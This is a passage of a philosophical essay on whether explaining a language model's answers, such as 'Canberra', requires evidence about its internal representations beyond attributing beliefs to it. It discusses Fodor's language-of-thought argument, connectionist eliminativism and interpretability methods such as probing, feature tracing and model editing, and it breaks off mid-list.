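# Whether explaining a language model's outputs takes more than attributing beliefs to it

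## Explaining a model's output by its beliefs and by its internals

Large language models are the text-producing programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Users explain a chatbot's answers much as they explain one another's, by saying that the chatbot said something because it believes it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, explain the same answers by reading and altering the numbers a model computes while producing its output. Whether anyone who has the first kind of explanation also needs the second depends a good deal on what "need" means, and a very small example is enough to distinguish the meanings.

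A language model asked for the capital of Australia will most likely answer "Canberra". Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, does so in a test answer printed in *Unlearning Climate Misinformation in Large Language Models* (2024), and places the city about 150 miles inland from the south-eastern coast. Why does the model answer "Canberra" and not "Sydney", which is larger and better known?

The everyday explanation of the model's answer is that it believes Canberra is the capital of Australia. A researcher might instead feed it the sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia", collect the numbers it computes and pass them to a small classifier, which labels the sentence "true". On this account, the model answered as it did because something inside it marks that sentence as true. Another researcher might trace the answer back through the computation to internal components that respond to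 Australia and to capital cities. Anyone can give the belief explanation without knowing that the model has inner workings, whereas the other two explanations are based entirely on them.

### What a language model computes

A model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which revises every list. In one step of this revision, called attention, a token's list takes in information from the tokens before it. The list for "is" at the end of "The capital of Australia is" can therefore carry information about Australia. The lists that the layers compute are the model's activations. The model uses the last list in the last layer to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The probability is presumably high for "Canberra" and low for "Sydney" and "a".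 Software then picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation for the next one. The philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) give roughly this account in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* before they ask whether such a system has beliefs. They also distinguish the activations, which are temporary and belong to one run, from the weights, the lasting numbers that determine what each layer does.

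Developers set the weights by training. They run the model on enormous amounts of text and adjust the weights to give the actual next token a higher probability. They then train it further on example conversations and on human ratings of its answers. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call it the redescription fallacy to infer from this history that the system only predicts tokens, and so cannot reason or do anything else of that sort, because the objective that shaped a system is not a complete description of what it does. They seem right about this, but the description above still doesn't settle whether any of the numbers is about Canberra.

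### What a belief explanation adds to the output

A proposition is what a sentence expresses, so "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and its German translation express the same proposition. A propositional attitude is a state directed at a proposition. Eric Schwitzgebel's *Belief* (2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes belief as the attitude of taking a proposition to be true; one can also hope that it is true, or doubt it. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers explains why both the proposition and the attitude matter for AI systems. Someone who knows only that a system has the concepts *kill* and *humans* active can't tell whether it represents the instruction to kill humans or the instruction not to. Someone who also knows the proposition still can't tell whether the system believes it, wants it, or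 is merely supposing it for argument's sake.

Belief attribution means explaining or predicting what a system does by saying that it believes some proposition, usually in combination with a desire. *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini 2025), an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives the example of someone who walks to the fridge because she thinks there is beer in it and wants one. For the model, the counterpart of the desire would be something like the goal of answering the question correctly. With a different goal, the same belief predicts a different output. If a teacher asks for three wrong options for a quiz question about Australia's capital, a model that believes the capital is Canberra should leave Canberra out. It should also answer "Canberra" when asked in French, and send a tourist who wants to see the federal parliament there. Without such predictions, saying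 that the model believes Canberra is the capital would only restate its output.

Some models fail such checks. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) prints a sample answer from a small model trained with the paper's proposed method. The answer opens with the same sentence as Llama 2's, which correctly says that the capital of Australia is Canberra. It then says that Canberra is the country's largest city, lies on the northern coast and has more than three million people. Because most of what the model goes on to say about Canberra is false, it is unclear whether it believes that Canberra is the capital. The errors don't rule this out, since people can be badly wrong about a city and still have beliefs about it. Chalmers suggests reading a stable wrong answer as a false belief, and an answer that shifts with the wording of the prompt as a sign of different judgements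 at different times. A single sample can't show which reading fits the claim about the northern coast.

### What researchers look for inside

Attributing a belief to a language model specifies the content of a state, which is what the state is about or says. It doesn't identify the vehicle, the physical or computational item that carries the content. In a printed sentence, the ink is the vehicle and the proposition is the content. In a language model, the vehicle might be a pattern in the activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that this distinction separates the question of what models represent from the question of which internal items do the representing. A representation here is an internal state that carries content and can affect what the system does because it carries that content. Machine-learning researchers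 often use the word more loosely, for any activation pattern.

Different internal processes can lead a model to the same correct answer. In the slides of a talk on language models, the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick (2024) describes two ways a model might complete a sentence about the capital of Poland with "Warsaw". It might rely on word associations, with "Poland" and "capital of" each making "Warsaw" more probable. Or it might work out the abstract relation between a country and its capital and apply that relation to Poland. Either process would also produce "Canberra" for Australia. The two should give different results in less familiar cases, such as an invented country whose capital the prompt has just named, because the model has no existing associations to draw on.

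One tool for telling such possibilities apart is a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property, such as the truth of a sentence, from a model's activations. Researchers first train the probe on examples whose answers they know. If it then outputs "true" for the Canberra sentence, the activations probably contain information associated with truth. Millière and Buckner stress that such a result is a correlation, and that the model may not use the information when it produces its answer. The probe may also have picked up something that merely tends to accompany truth, such as how often people write sentences of that kind.

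A feature is a direction or unit in activation space that responds to something a person can name, such as Australia. Researchers also use the word for the thing in the world that the direction or unit responds to. Williams and colleagues attribute this confusion to conflating the vehicle, which is the internal item, with its content. Using "feature" only for the vehicle is safer. Feature attribution assigns parts of the input, or internal features, a share of responsibility for an output. For example, it might assign the word "Australia" in the question most of the responsibility for the output "Canberra".

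The nearest published case for internal features is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their company, Anthropic. Given the beginning of a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model continued with "Austin". The researchers traced this answer to groups of features with labels such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Because the tracing uses a simplified stand-in for the model, they treat the result as a hypothesis and test it on the model itself by steering, which is changing activations along a chosen direction during a run to see how the output changes. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that something related to Texas helps produce "Austin", although they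 also found signs of a shortcut that runs alongside the two-step route through Texas.

Each of those labels names a state, or a kind of word to say next, rather than a whole proposition, and the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas appears nowhere in the feature explanation. Chalmers expects this gap to be common, because he thinks such methods suit concepts better than propositions. So a person who has the entire feature explanation of "Canberra" still has to work out what it implies about belief. The belief may lie in the weights, where Chalmers would put a standing belief that is not currently active, and the active features may only show it being used. Or perhaps no particular part of the model is the belief.

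### Three senses of "needed"

Someone might say that researchers need to look inside the model before anyone can explain the output "Canberra" by a belief. This could mean that internal states are *needed for truth*. On this reading, "it believes that Canberra is the capital" is false unless the model contains a state of the right kind, whether or not anyone has found it.

Findings about internals are *needed for explanation* if beliefs cannot explain some outputs. A belief about the capital is enough to explain the answer "Canberra", but not why the small model put the city on the northern coast. One can always credit the model with a further belief that Canberra is on the northern coast, but if that belief shows up nowhere else, it seems only to restate the output, and the error remains unexplained.

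A model's internals are *needed as evidence* if nobody can tell which belief attribution is correct without examining them. A model might output "Canberra" because it is answering sincerely, or because the prompt gives it the role of a quiz contestant who happens to be right. Behaviour would be enough evidence if further questions could distinguish these cases, but if no practicable set of questions could, the evidence would have to come from the model's activations.

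A person can accept one of these claims and reject another. Someone who thinks that beliefs, in people and in machines, are internal states will accept that a model must have such a state for a belief attribution to be true. She may still deny that internals are needed as evidence. She can tell from her neighbour's answers and travel plans, without a brain scan, that he believes Canberra is the capital, and she may judge the model the same way. Someone else may think that believing is a matter of how a system behaves across a very wide range of situations, so no special internal state is needed for the attribution to be true. But since nobody can try every prompt, he may also think that the only reliable way to learn how the model would behave on the untried ones is to study what produces its answers.

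Someone may think that Llama 2's answers are sufficient evidence that it believes Canberra is the capital, and still want an account of its internals to make sense of an answer like "the northern coast". Conversely, someone may insist that a belief needs a vehicle, an internal state that carries it, but find the details of that state irrelevant to why the model said "Canberra", just as the chemistry of ink is irrelevant to why a driver turned left at a road sign.

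Philosophers sometimes ask instead whether one kind of explanation is ineliminable, meaning that removing it would leave something about the output unexplained or leave another explanation without support. An explanation by internals meets the first condition if the internals are needed to explain something about the output. It meets the second if, without the internals, the belief explanation would be false or nobody would have good reason to accept it.

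We can apply the same test to belief explanations by imagining a complete description of the computation that led to "Canberra", including every activation but not mentioning belief. Chalmers grants that such an explanation will often predict better than one in terms of beliefs and goals. He still thinks that people would find it very hard to follow and would not learn from it why the system acted as it did, and that it might miss generalisations. Here, the generalisation is that the answer in French, the wrong options for the quiz and the advice to the tourist all fit one belief, which a list of activations for each run would not show. If he is right, both kinds of explanation could be ineliminable, and he describes himself as a pluralist about explanation.

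### Two answers about what believing is

Much of the disagreement over whether explaining a model's outputs takes more than attributing beliefs to it comes from a disagreement about what belief is. According to representationalism, believing that Canberra is the capital of Australia means having an internal representation with that content and the right causal role. On this view, a system without such a representation lacks the belief, even if it answers questions about the capital correctly. Jerry Fodor defended representationalism by arguing that psychological explanations presuppose internal representations.

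According to interpretationism, a view many philosophers associate with Daniel Dennett, a system believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia if the best interpretation of its behaviour includes that belief. On this view, the system's internals matter to the attribution only through the behaviour they make possible.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates the difference with Rudolfo, an alien who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan. He behaves like an ordinary person in everything he does or would do. It seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, though nobody knows what is in his head. An interpretationist can attribute the belief to him on the basis of his behavior alone. A representationalist can agree that Rudolfo very probably has the belief, because she thinks nothing could behave like this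 without internal representations, but she would have to withdraw the attribution if his head turned out to contain none.

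## Fodor's argument that psychology needs mental representations

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor (1935–2017) gave the best-known reasons for representationalism, mainly in *The Language of Thought* (1975), the article "Propositional Attitudes" (1978) and *Psychosemantics* (1987). The numbering below is not his, but the premises are:

1. People explain thought and action by generalisations about beliefs and desires, and many of these generalisations are roughly true.
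2. The generalisations hold whatever the beliefs are about, so stating them takes variables that range over contents.
3. Anyone who accepts a theory must accept that the things its variables range over exist.
4. Beliefs and desires cause behaviour, and they cause one another.
5. Thinking is computation, and a computation has to operate on something.
6. Thought is productive (people can think indefinitely many new thoughts) and systematic (anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John).
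7. So believing something involves having an internal representation with that content, and the representation has parts, much as a sentence does.

Premises 1 to 3 are about the form of psychological generalisations, and they support only a conclusion about propositions. Fodor needs the other three premises to reach a conclusion about something inside the person.

### Generalising over what people believe

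Suppose a woman believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and also believes that if Canberra is the capital, the federal parliament meets there. She very probably believes that the parliament meets in Canberra, or will as soon as the question comes up. This has nothing to do with Canberra in particular. If she believes that it is Sunday, and that if it is Sunday the library is closed, she will believe that the library is closed. The general statement is:

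> For any x, p and q, if x believes p and believes that if p then q, then, other things equal, x believes q.

Here x stands for any person, and p and q for any propositions. "Other things equal" allows for people who are tired or distracted, or who have never put the two beliefs together.

Fodor's main example in *Psychosemantics* connects belief with desire and action. If someone wants P, believes that P won't happen unless Q does, and believes that she can bring Q about, then, other things equal, she tries to bring Q about. A man who wants to catch the early train, and thinks he will miss it unless he sets an alarm, will try to set one. Fodor points out that the repeated letters matter because they require the same content to appear in different states. If the man wants to catch a train but thinks of the alarm only as a way to hear a radio programme, the generalisation doesn't apply to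 him.

Fodor doubts that anyone could do without such generalisations. Behaviourists looked for laws of behaviour that mention only the environment and the organism's movements, and in his view they found hardly any. A burnt child avoids the fire, for example, but which movements count as avoiding it depends on where the child and the fire are. The generalisations could be indispensable in practice and still be false, but they predict a great deal, as interpretationists also accept.

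### One unstructured predicate for each belief

In "Propositional Attitudes", Fodor says he thinks it is hopeless to avoid talk of contents by treating "believes-that-Canberra-is-the-capital" as one long word, with the verb fused to its object. The whole phrase would then be a simple predicate like "is asleep", true of some people and false of others, and "Canberra" would contribute no more to its meaning than "rat" does to the meaning of "celebrate".

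The problem is easier to see if we abbreviate the long words. Let F stand for "believes-that-Canberra-is-the-capital", G for "believes-that-if-Canberra-is-the-capital-parliament-meets-there" and H for "believes-that-parliament-meets-there". We can still state a true law: other things equal, anyone who is F and G is H. The library needs a separate law with three new letters, and the letters don't show that the two laws have anything in common. A thousand propositions give 999,000 ordered pairs of different ones, and each pair needs its own law. Every conditional is also a proposition that someone can believe, so it can serve as the p or q of a further law, and the list has no end. Someone who had learned all the laws but one could not work out the missing one from the others.

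The fused reading also removes the connection between belief and the other attitudes. One person may fear that it will rain while another believes that it will. On this reading, the words "it will rain" occur in both descriptions only by an accident of spelling, and the law about the man and his alarm clock cannot be stated.

A defender could instead say that all sentences of this form are true: "if someone believes that … and believes that if … then –––, she believes that –––". That recovers the pattern, but it does so by treating "believes that" as followed by a slot that different sentences can fill, so the predicate is no longer unstructured. Fodor seems to me clearly right about this, and his point doesn't depend on any view about brains.

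### What the variables range over

In "On What There Is" (1948), the American philosopher W. V. Quine proposed a test for what people must believe exists if they accept a theory. They are committed to the existence of whatever the theory's variables must range over for the theory to be true. Anyone who holds that there is a prime number between 13 and 18 is committed to the existence of at least one number, 17. Anyone who holds that some dogs are white is committed to the existence of dogs, but not of a further thing called whiteness.

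The generalisation about belief has variables for people and for what they believe. By Quine's test, those who accept it must accept that there are things people believe, and propositions are the usual candidates. In the 1978 article, Fodor notes that "John believes that it is raining" entails that there is something John believes, but he treats this as a sign of the commitment, not a proof of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) describes realists like him as taking everyday psychology to have "heavy-duty" commitments to inner items with contents and causal powers. On "light-duty" readings, people can use the same generalisations to predict behaviour without believing in such items.

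Some philosophers deny that belief is a relation to a proposition, and McKinsey (1999), in *The Semantics of Belief Ascriptions*, collects evidence against reading "S believes that p" that way. The logician Arthur Prior suggested that "believes that" joins a name to a whole sentence, much as "and" joins two sentences, without referring to anything that the sentence expresses. On Prior's reading the generalisation keeps its variables, but they stand in for sentences and might not range over objects. This gives a third option besides treating belief as a relation to a proposition or as an unstructured predicate. If Prior is right, premise 3 establishes less than Fodor wants. This does limited damage to his argument, because the premises about causes and computation require only that beliefs have contents which recur from one state to another.

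### The gap between propositions and heads

Even if the variables range over propositions, we can't infer anything about what is inside anyone's head. The proposition that Canberra is the capital has no weight or location, and millions of people can believe it at once. Premises 1 to 3 don't rule out that the generalisation is true of Rudolfo, the alien tax lawyer, while nothing in his head corresponds to p or q.

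Fodor's 1978 article is largely about how to fill this gap. In lecture notes on the article, Protevi (2016) lists five conditions that Fodor sets for a theory of propositional attitudes. Such a theory should treat the attitudes as relations and explain why verbs of believing behave so much like verbs of saying. It should also explain how someone can think the evening star beautiful and the morning star ugly, although both are Venus. Finally, it should give the objects of belief a logical form and fit psychologists' findings about mental processes.

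Fodor first considers a theory from Rudolf Carnap, on which a belief relates a person to a sentence of her own language that she is disposed to utter. This theory can distinguish two beliefs about Venus, since "the evening star is beautiful" and "the morning star is beautiful" are different sentences. But animals seem to have beliefs without having any sentences to utter, and a child seems to need beliefs in order to learn her first language. Fodor therefore keeps the sentences but places them in an internal system of representation that nobody speaks. His theory still includes propositions, and a person is related to a proposition by having an internal sentence that expresses it.

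The strength of this argument depends on whether Fodor considered every candidate. He shows that internal sentences would meet the five conditions and that spoken ones would not, but something he didn't consider might also meet them. He claims only that his theory works well and better than the alternatives.

### Beliefs as causes

Propositions are abstract objects, which don't cause anything, so if beliefs cause behaviour, a belief has to be more than a proposition. In *Psychosemantics*, Fodor insists that the same thing has both the content and the causal powers. Hamlet's belief that Claudius killed his father is true because of how his father died, and that same belief makes him treat Gertrude badly. Beliefs also cause other beliefs. Hamlet believes that somebody killed his father because he believes that Claudius did.

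This premise implies that the believer has concrete states that cause behaviour. Most people would grant it, because "she took an umbrella because she thought it would rain" sounds like a statement about causes. But it doesn't imply that each belief is a separate internal item. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, accepts that everyday psychology describes inner causes, but argues that it isn't substantively committed to any account of how those causes are realised. She compares beliefs to the gene responsible for sickle cell anaemia. Geneticists can correctly say that the gene causes the condition even if the complicated structure that realises it has no special role in the laws of biochemistry.

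A thing can have content and cause something without causing it because of that content. A heavy dictionary can hold a door open whatever is printed in it. Fodor needs beliefs to have effects that fit what they are about. He illustrates the fit with Sherlock Holmes, who tells Watson in "The Speckled Band" how he came to suspect a snake. Holmes had noticed a ventilator and a dummy bell-rope. These observations caused his suspicion and are also decent evidence for it. How could a physical process take a person from one thought to another that the first supports?

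### Thinking as computation

Fodor's answer is that computers already do something like this. Imagine a machine that stores strings of marks. Its only procedure is to print B whenever it holds both A and A→B, where A and B can be any strings. The machine responds only to the shapes of the marks. But if A means that Canberra is the capital, and B means that parliament meets in Canberra, the machine has printed a correct conclusion about Australia. It would do the same with the library example, or with any other p and q. The generalisation about belief therefore has a counterpart that is true of this machine, and the procedure explains why.

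Fodor compares the form, or syntax, of a symbol to the geometry of a key, which determines which locks the key will open. Logicians have shown that rules about form can, within limits, match relations of meaning such as entailment. A machine that responds only to form can therefore process symbols in ways that fit their meaning. This is the main thing computation adds to causation, and Fodor posits symbols in the head because a proposition has no shape for a mechanism to respond to.

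Fodor gives an earlier and blunter version of the premise in *The Language of Thought*. He argues that the only remotely plausible models of cognition are computational, that computation presupposes a system of representations, and that a remotely plausible theory is better than none. Psychologists who accept the models are therefore provisionally committed to representations. His first case is choice. On the standard model, an agent considers several actions, works out the probable consequences of each, ranks the consequences and acts accordingly. Fodor writes of this model, "No representations, no computations. No computations, no model." Most of the actions considered never happen, so they can't cause anything, but representations of them can.

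His second case is learning. In a typical experiment, a subject sorts cards showing red or black circles or squares and is rewarded for putting red circles and black squares in the same pile. After any number of trials, infinitely many rules fit the rewards so far but give different results for the next card. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated the general point with the word "grue", which applies to emeralds that are green and in the sample observed so far, or else blue and outside it. Every emerald in the sample supports "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green". People choose "green", and Fodor thinks this is because they rank hypotheses by simplicity. He says that, as far as anyone can tell, the simplicity of a hypothesis depends on the words and grammar used to express it. If learners are sensitive to simplicity, then, they must represent the hypotheses in some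 particular form.

Of Fodor's considerations, this one bears most directly on vehicles, because it concerns a difference in how a hypothesis is expressed. It isn't conclusive, because people may have evolved to group things by colour in the ordinary way, so that they never consider grue and don't have to compare two formulas. Fodor could answer that such a bias explains the emerald case but not the odd rules that people learn in card-sorting experiments. That answer would depend heavily on the details of those experiments.

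The premise about computation is an inference to the best available explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* calls the 1975 argument abductive, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* discusses it under the heading "The Only Game in Town". An argument of this kind gets weaker once there is a rival explanation. In the decades after 1975, researchers built networks that don't obviously manipulate symbols, and William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued that some of them contain nothing like individual beliefs.

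### Which beliefs need a representation

Fodor's theory has two parts. First, to believe that p is to have an internal symbol that means p and plays a certain functional role, or, in his shorthand, is in the "belief box". Second, mental processes are causal sequences of such symbols.

Fodor admits that the first part is too strong, because people believe many things they have never thought of. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of the belief that Ronald McDonald was not president of the United States. Most readers held this belief, if they held it at all, only in the sense that they would have agreed to it. On the representationalist view, its content was easy to derive from what they already represented. Fodor similarly says that having a belief that isn't currently active means being disposed to produce the representation.

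A thinker also doesn't have to represent the rules she thinks by. The machine with the arrows contains no string that says what to do with arrows, because that rule is built into how it works. If the machine could use only written rules, it would need a second rule for applying the first, a third for applying the second, and so on, and it would never start. Fodor uses this point to answer Dennett's example of a chess program that acts on a principle that isn't written anywhere in it.

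The remaining requirement is "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation", which means that if having a thought is a step in a mental process, there must be a symbol with that content. Fodor accepts that his theory is false if this requirement fails. When the woman reasons from the two beliefs about Canberra to the third, the requirement implies that all three beliefs need representations, but the general principle she follows does not.

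### Productivity and systematicity

In the appendix to *Psychosemantics*, "Why there STILL has to be a language of thought", Fodor imagines an opponent called Aunty. She concedes that beliefs and desires exist and that there is a fact of the matter about their contents, but asks why any of this requires a language. Her question separates two claims that are easy to confuse, that thinkers have internal representations and that these representations are structured like sentences. Productivity and systematicity bear mainly on the second claim.

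The argument from productivity starts from people's ability to understand kinds of situations they have never met before. There seems to be no limit to how complicated a situation someone can represent, apart from limits of memory and lifespan. A finite brain can't store a separate symbol for each of infinitely many situations, but it can store a finite stock of parts and rules for combining them. The argument's weakness is that it must treat the limits of memory and time as incidental, since nobody has ever had infinitely many thoughts.

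The argument from systematicity avoids this assumption. Suppose a creature could have only four thoughts: that John loves John, that John loves Mary, that Mary loves John and that Mary loves Mary. If creatures that can think one of these can regularly think the others, that still needs explaining. If each thought were a single unstructured symbol, we might expect to find people who could think that John loves Mary but not that Mary loves John. If the symbols have parts for John, Mary and loving, someone who can think one of these thoughts can naturally think the other. Reasoning is similar. Someone who can infer "it is raining" from "it is raining and it is cold" can make the same kind of inference about other subjects, presumably because the thoughts they start from share a form.

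Fodor takes much of his evidence from language. According to *Some Remarks on Jerry Fodor's Arguments for a Language of Thought*, he argues that understanding sentences is systematic because sentences have constituents, so if thinking is systematic in the same way, thoughts must have constituents too. The article says he connects sentences to thoughts by assuming that language functions to express thought, so that understanding a sentence means grasping the thought behind it. A critic can reply that some of the structure belongs only to the sentences.

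Even if thoughts do have parts, the parts need not be arranged as in a sentence. A map is not a sentence, yet a map that can show Canberra south of Sydney can also show Sydney south of Canberra. Tim Crane (1990), in an article also called *The Language of Thought*, explains that the hypothesis is meant quite literally, so that someone who has a belief has a sentence with that content written in her head. A person could doubt this and still think that beliefs are internal representations of some other kind. The doubt hardly matters to the question of whether beliefs need internal representations at all, because premise 6 would still support representations with parts, which is more than Rudolfo's behaviour shows.

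### Temperatures and numbers

One objection is that laws can quantify over the contents of beliefs without those contents being represented inside the believer. Paul Churchland, in *Scientific Realism and the Plasticity of Mind* (1979), compared "believes that p" with the numerical expressions of physics, and Robert Matthews developed a theory of belief attribution along these lines in *The Measure of Mind* (2007). For example, for any number n, if the temperature of a gas in a sealed, rigid container rises from n to 2n kelvin, its pressure roughly doubles. This law quantifies over numbers, and if "has-a-temperature-of-300-kelvin" were an unstructured predicate, we would need endless separate laws instead. But the law doesn't require the gas to contain numerals.

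Physicists use numbers to pick out temperatures because relations among the numbers match relations among the temperatures. Perhaps people use propositions to pick out states of believers for the same reason. When we say that a woman believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, we would be using that proposition to locate her state in a large system of possible states, much as we use the number 300 to pick out the temperature of a gas. Her state would be real and would have effects, but it need not contain anything that stands for Canberra.

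I think this defeats any attempt to infer internal representations directly from premises 1 to 3. Pointing out that beliefs are causes doesn't help much either, because temperatures are causes too. Heating the gas, for example, raises its pressure.

Fodor's argument is stronger if he combines causation with computation. Physicists can explain why the law about gases holds: when a gas is heated, its molecules move faster and hit the walls harder and more often. Nothing in that explanation has to stand for a number. For beliefs, we need to explain why states that we pick out by propositions cause one another in a pattern that follows the logic of those propositions. For any p and q, the belief that p and the belief that if p then q together lead to the belief that q. This is easy to understand if the conditional belief contains a part that matches the belief that p, as the string A→B contains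 A. A temperature of 600 kelvin doesn't contain a temperature of 300 kelvin in any similar way.

We can also describe a pocket calculator's behaviour by a law about numbers: for any m and n in its range, if someone enters m plus n, it displays their sum. But it would be odd to stop at this law, because the calculator gets the sums right by having internal states that stand for the numbers and a mechanism that operates on those states. Fodor's reply to the measurement objection is, in effect, that a thinker is more like the calculator than like the gas.

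Whether that is so depends on how the thinker works, and the form of our belief attributions can't settle it. A defender of the measurement view can agree that some mechanism makes people reason as they do, but deny that it has to contain one item for each proposition. Fodor objects that nobody has described another mechanism that would produce such reasoning. That was a strong point in 1975, but someone could always answer it by building a different kind of machine that reasons that way.

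### What follows if the argument works

If all the premises hold, thinkers have internal representations, which affect what they think and do in ways that depend on the representations' contents. An explanation that attributes to someone a belief that plays a part in her reasoning is then true only if she has a representation with that content. Fodor doesn't conclude that anyone has to find the representation before giving the explanation, and he discusses the beliefs of Hamlet and Holmes without considering their brains.

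The argument also leaves open what makes a representation mean what it does, which Protevi's notes list among the questions unanswered at the end of the 1978 article. It doesn't establish where a representation is located either. "Belief box" is a label for a causal role, and something spread out can play that role. A computer, for example, can store a document in fragments across a disk and still open, copy and delete it as a single file. Someone who accepted every premise would conclude that the woman in the example has a representation that means Canberra is the capital of Australia, but wouldn't know where in her head to look for it.

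## Applying the argument to language models

Fodor wrote about people and animals, but his reasoning needs few changes to apply to language models. Suppose a model answers "Canberra", and its user explains this by saying that it believes Canberra is the capital of Australia. With p standing for any proposition, the transferred argument is:

1. Anyone who explains a model's output by its belief that p is committed to an internal state of the model that has the content p and helped to cause the output.
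2. Such a state is a representation.
3. Researchers identify the representations in a neural network by probing and feature attribution.
4. So nobody can leave the results of probing and feature attribution out of the explanation.

Step (1) adapts Fodor's view that beliefs have contents and cause behaviour, and step (2) is close to a definition. Step (3) has no counterpart in his work, since he had no way to look for the symbols he posited. The argument's conclusion also goes beyond Fodor's.

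### A network trained on sixteen sentences

Philosophers applied something like step (1) to neural networks decades before ChatGPT, and some concluded that beliefs might not exist. Connectionism models the mind as a network of simple units joined by weighted connections. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argue in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that if certain networks of this kind are correct models of human memory, people have no beliefs. Eliminativism about beliefs is the view that there are none, just as there is no caloric, the fluid that scientists once identified with heat.

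The argument starts from an ordinary assumption about beliefs that Ramsey and colleagues call propositional modularity. On this assumption, beliefs have contents, cause behaviour and other beliefs, and are functionally discrete, so that someone can gain, lose or act on one belief separately from the rest. For example, Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

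Inspector Clouseau's suspicions about a butler illustrate how someone can act on one belief separately from another. The butler says he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs. Either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying. People assume that there is normally a fact about which belief he reasoned from, and that he might have used only the one about the train.

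Ramsey and colleagues then built Network A, which had 16 input units, four hidden units between input and output, and one output unit. They trained it on sixteen coded sentences, such as "Dogs have fur", until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. It also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in its training set. If each unit connects to every unit in the next layer, as is usual, Network A stores everything it has learned in 68 connection weights and five biases, which are numbers added at the hidden and output units.

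None of these 73 numbers is specific to one sentence. Many of them contribute to the output for "Dogs have fur" and also to the outputs for other sentences. Ramsey and colleagues therefore think it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of one proposition caused a given output. They think people assume that the corresponding question about Clouseau has an answer.

They also trained a second network, Network B, on the same sixteen sentences and one more. Older models of memory give each proposition its own node, so the added sentence would have a node of its own. But Networks A and B differed in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the added sentence. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because networks that start from different random weights usually differ throughout even when they learn the same sentences. Still, both networks could model someone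 who believes that dogs have fur, as could indefinitely many others, and these networks have nothing in common that a connectionist could describe in terms of units and weights. Everyday psychology treats people who believe that dogs have fur as a single kind and generalises about them, but if human memory works like these networks, there is no such kind.

The conclusion is conditional on the networks being good models of memory, and Ramsey and colleagues don't argue that they are. Some critics objected that people can learn a single fact by being told it, whereas such a network would need retraining. Ramsey and colleagues reply that a conditional with a false antecedent is true, so they "win by default" if the networks are bad models of memory. That reply defends the conditional but makes it uninteresting.

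The conditional is more interesting when applied to language models because they are networks themselves, so it doesn't matter whether they are good models of human memory. We only have to ask whether they store what they have learned the way Network A does. If they do, and if the commitment in step (1) includes functional discreteness, then no language model has ever output "Canberra" because it believed that Canberra is the capital.

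### Whether beliefs have to be separable

The main reply to Ramsey and colleagues is that people who talk about beliefs aren't committed to separable inner states. Egan grants that it is hard to see how connectionism could vindicate everyday psychology, but denies that this would make everyday psychology false. Quantum physics doesn't vindicate the everyday view of middle-sized objects either, and it doesn't follow that there are no tables or chairs. Bogdan (2015) goes further, arguing that commonsense psychology is a practice of gathering, using and sharing information about other people, not an early theory of the mind, and that it involves no commitment to a definite mental architecture. Stich, one of the three eliminativists, later co-wrote *What is folk psychology?* (Stich and Ravenscroft 1994), which argues that the phrase "folk psychology" is ambiguous. This raises a related difficulty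 for eliminativists, who need the phrase to name a theory that could turn out to be false.

Ramsey and colleagues give an example that is hard for this reply. Alice goes to her office because she wants to send some e-mails or because she wants to talk to her research assistant. She has both desires, and either would have been enough, but people assume that she might have gone only because of the assistant. Someone who rejects separable states could try to explain this by what Alice would have done if she hadn't wanted to see the assistant. But she would have gone anyway to send the e-mails, so this doesn't settle which desire she acted on. Other facts about her behaviour might help, such as whether she looks for the assistant before she turns on her computer. If none did, people would have to accept either that the question has no answer or that it concerns separate states inside her. Egan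 and Bogdan therefore seem right that beliefs in general don't have to be separable, but some ordinary explanations appear to single out one belief among several.

Another reply is that networks do store propositions separately, in a way that isn't obvious from the individual weights. For example, the activations might contain a distinct pattern for each proposition. But such a pattern would be at most a belief the network is using at that moment. A lasting belief, like Henry's about the keys, would need something in the weights that researchers could alter without disturbing the rest.

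Kevin Meng and colleagues tried to make such an alteration in 2022 in the language model GPT-J. As Chalmers recounts, they gave it the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it continued with "Paris". They corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" until the model no longer produced "Paris", then restored the original activations one place at a time to see which ones brought "Paris" back. Apart from the activations just before the output, those in one middle layer mattered most. The researchers then adjusted that layer's weights so that the model produced "Rome". The edited model also produced advice to fly to Rome to see the Eiffel Tower.

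The edit to GPT-J is the kind of change that Ramsey and colleagues thought made no sense for Network A. However, the edited model did not continue "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Chalmers takes such failures as a sign that the method isn't revealing a robust representation of the proposition. The edit may have changed only how the model continues phrases that begin with the tower. Perhaps functional discreteness comes in degrees, and GPT-J has more of it than Network A but less than people attribute to Henry.

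### Representations that may not be beliefs

Current writers on language models start from a more basic question than Ramsey and colleagues did, which is whether the models represent anything. Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions from different theories of representation:

- An internal state carries information about the world.
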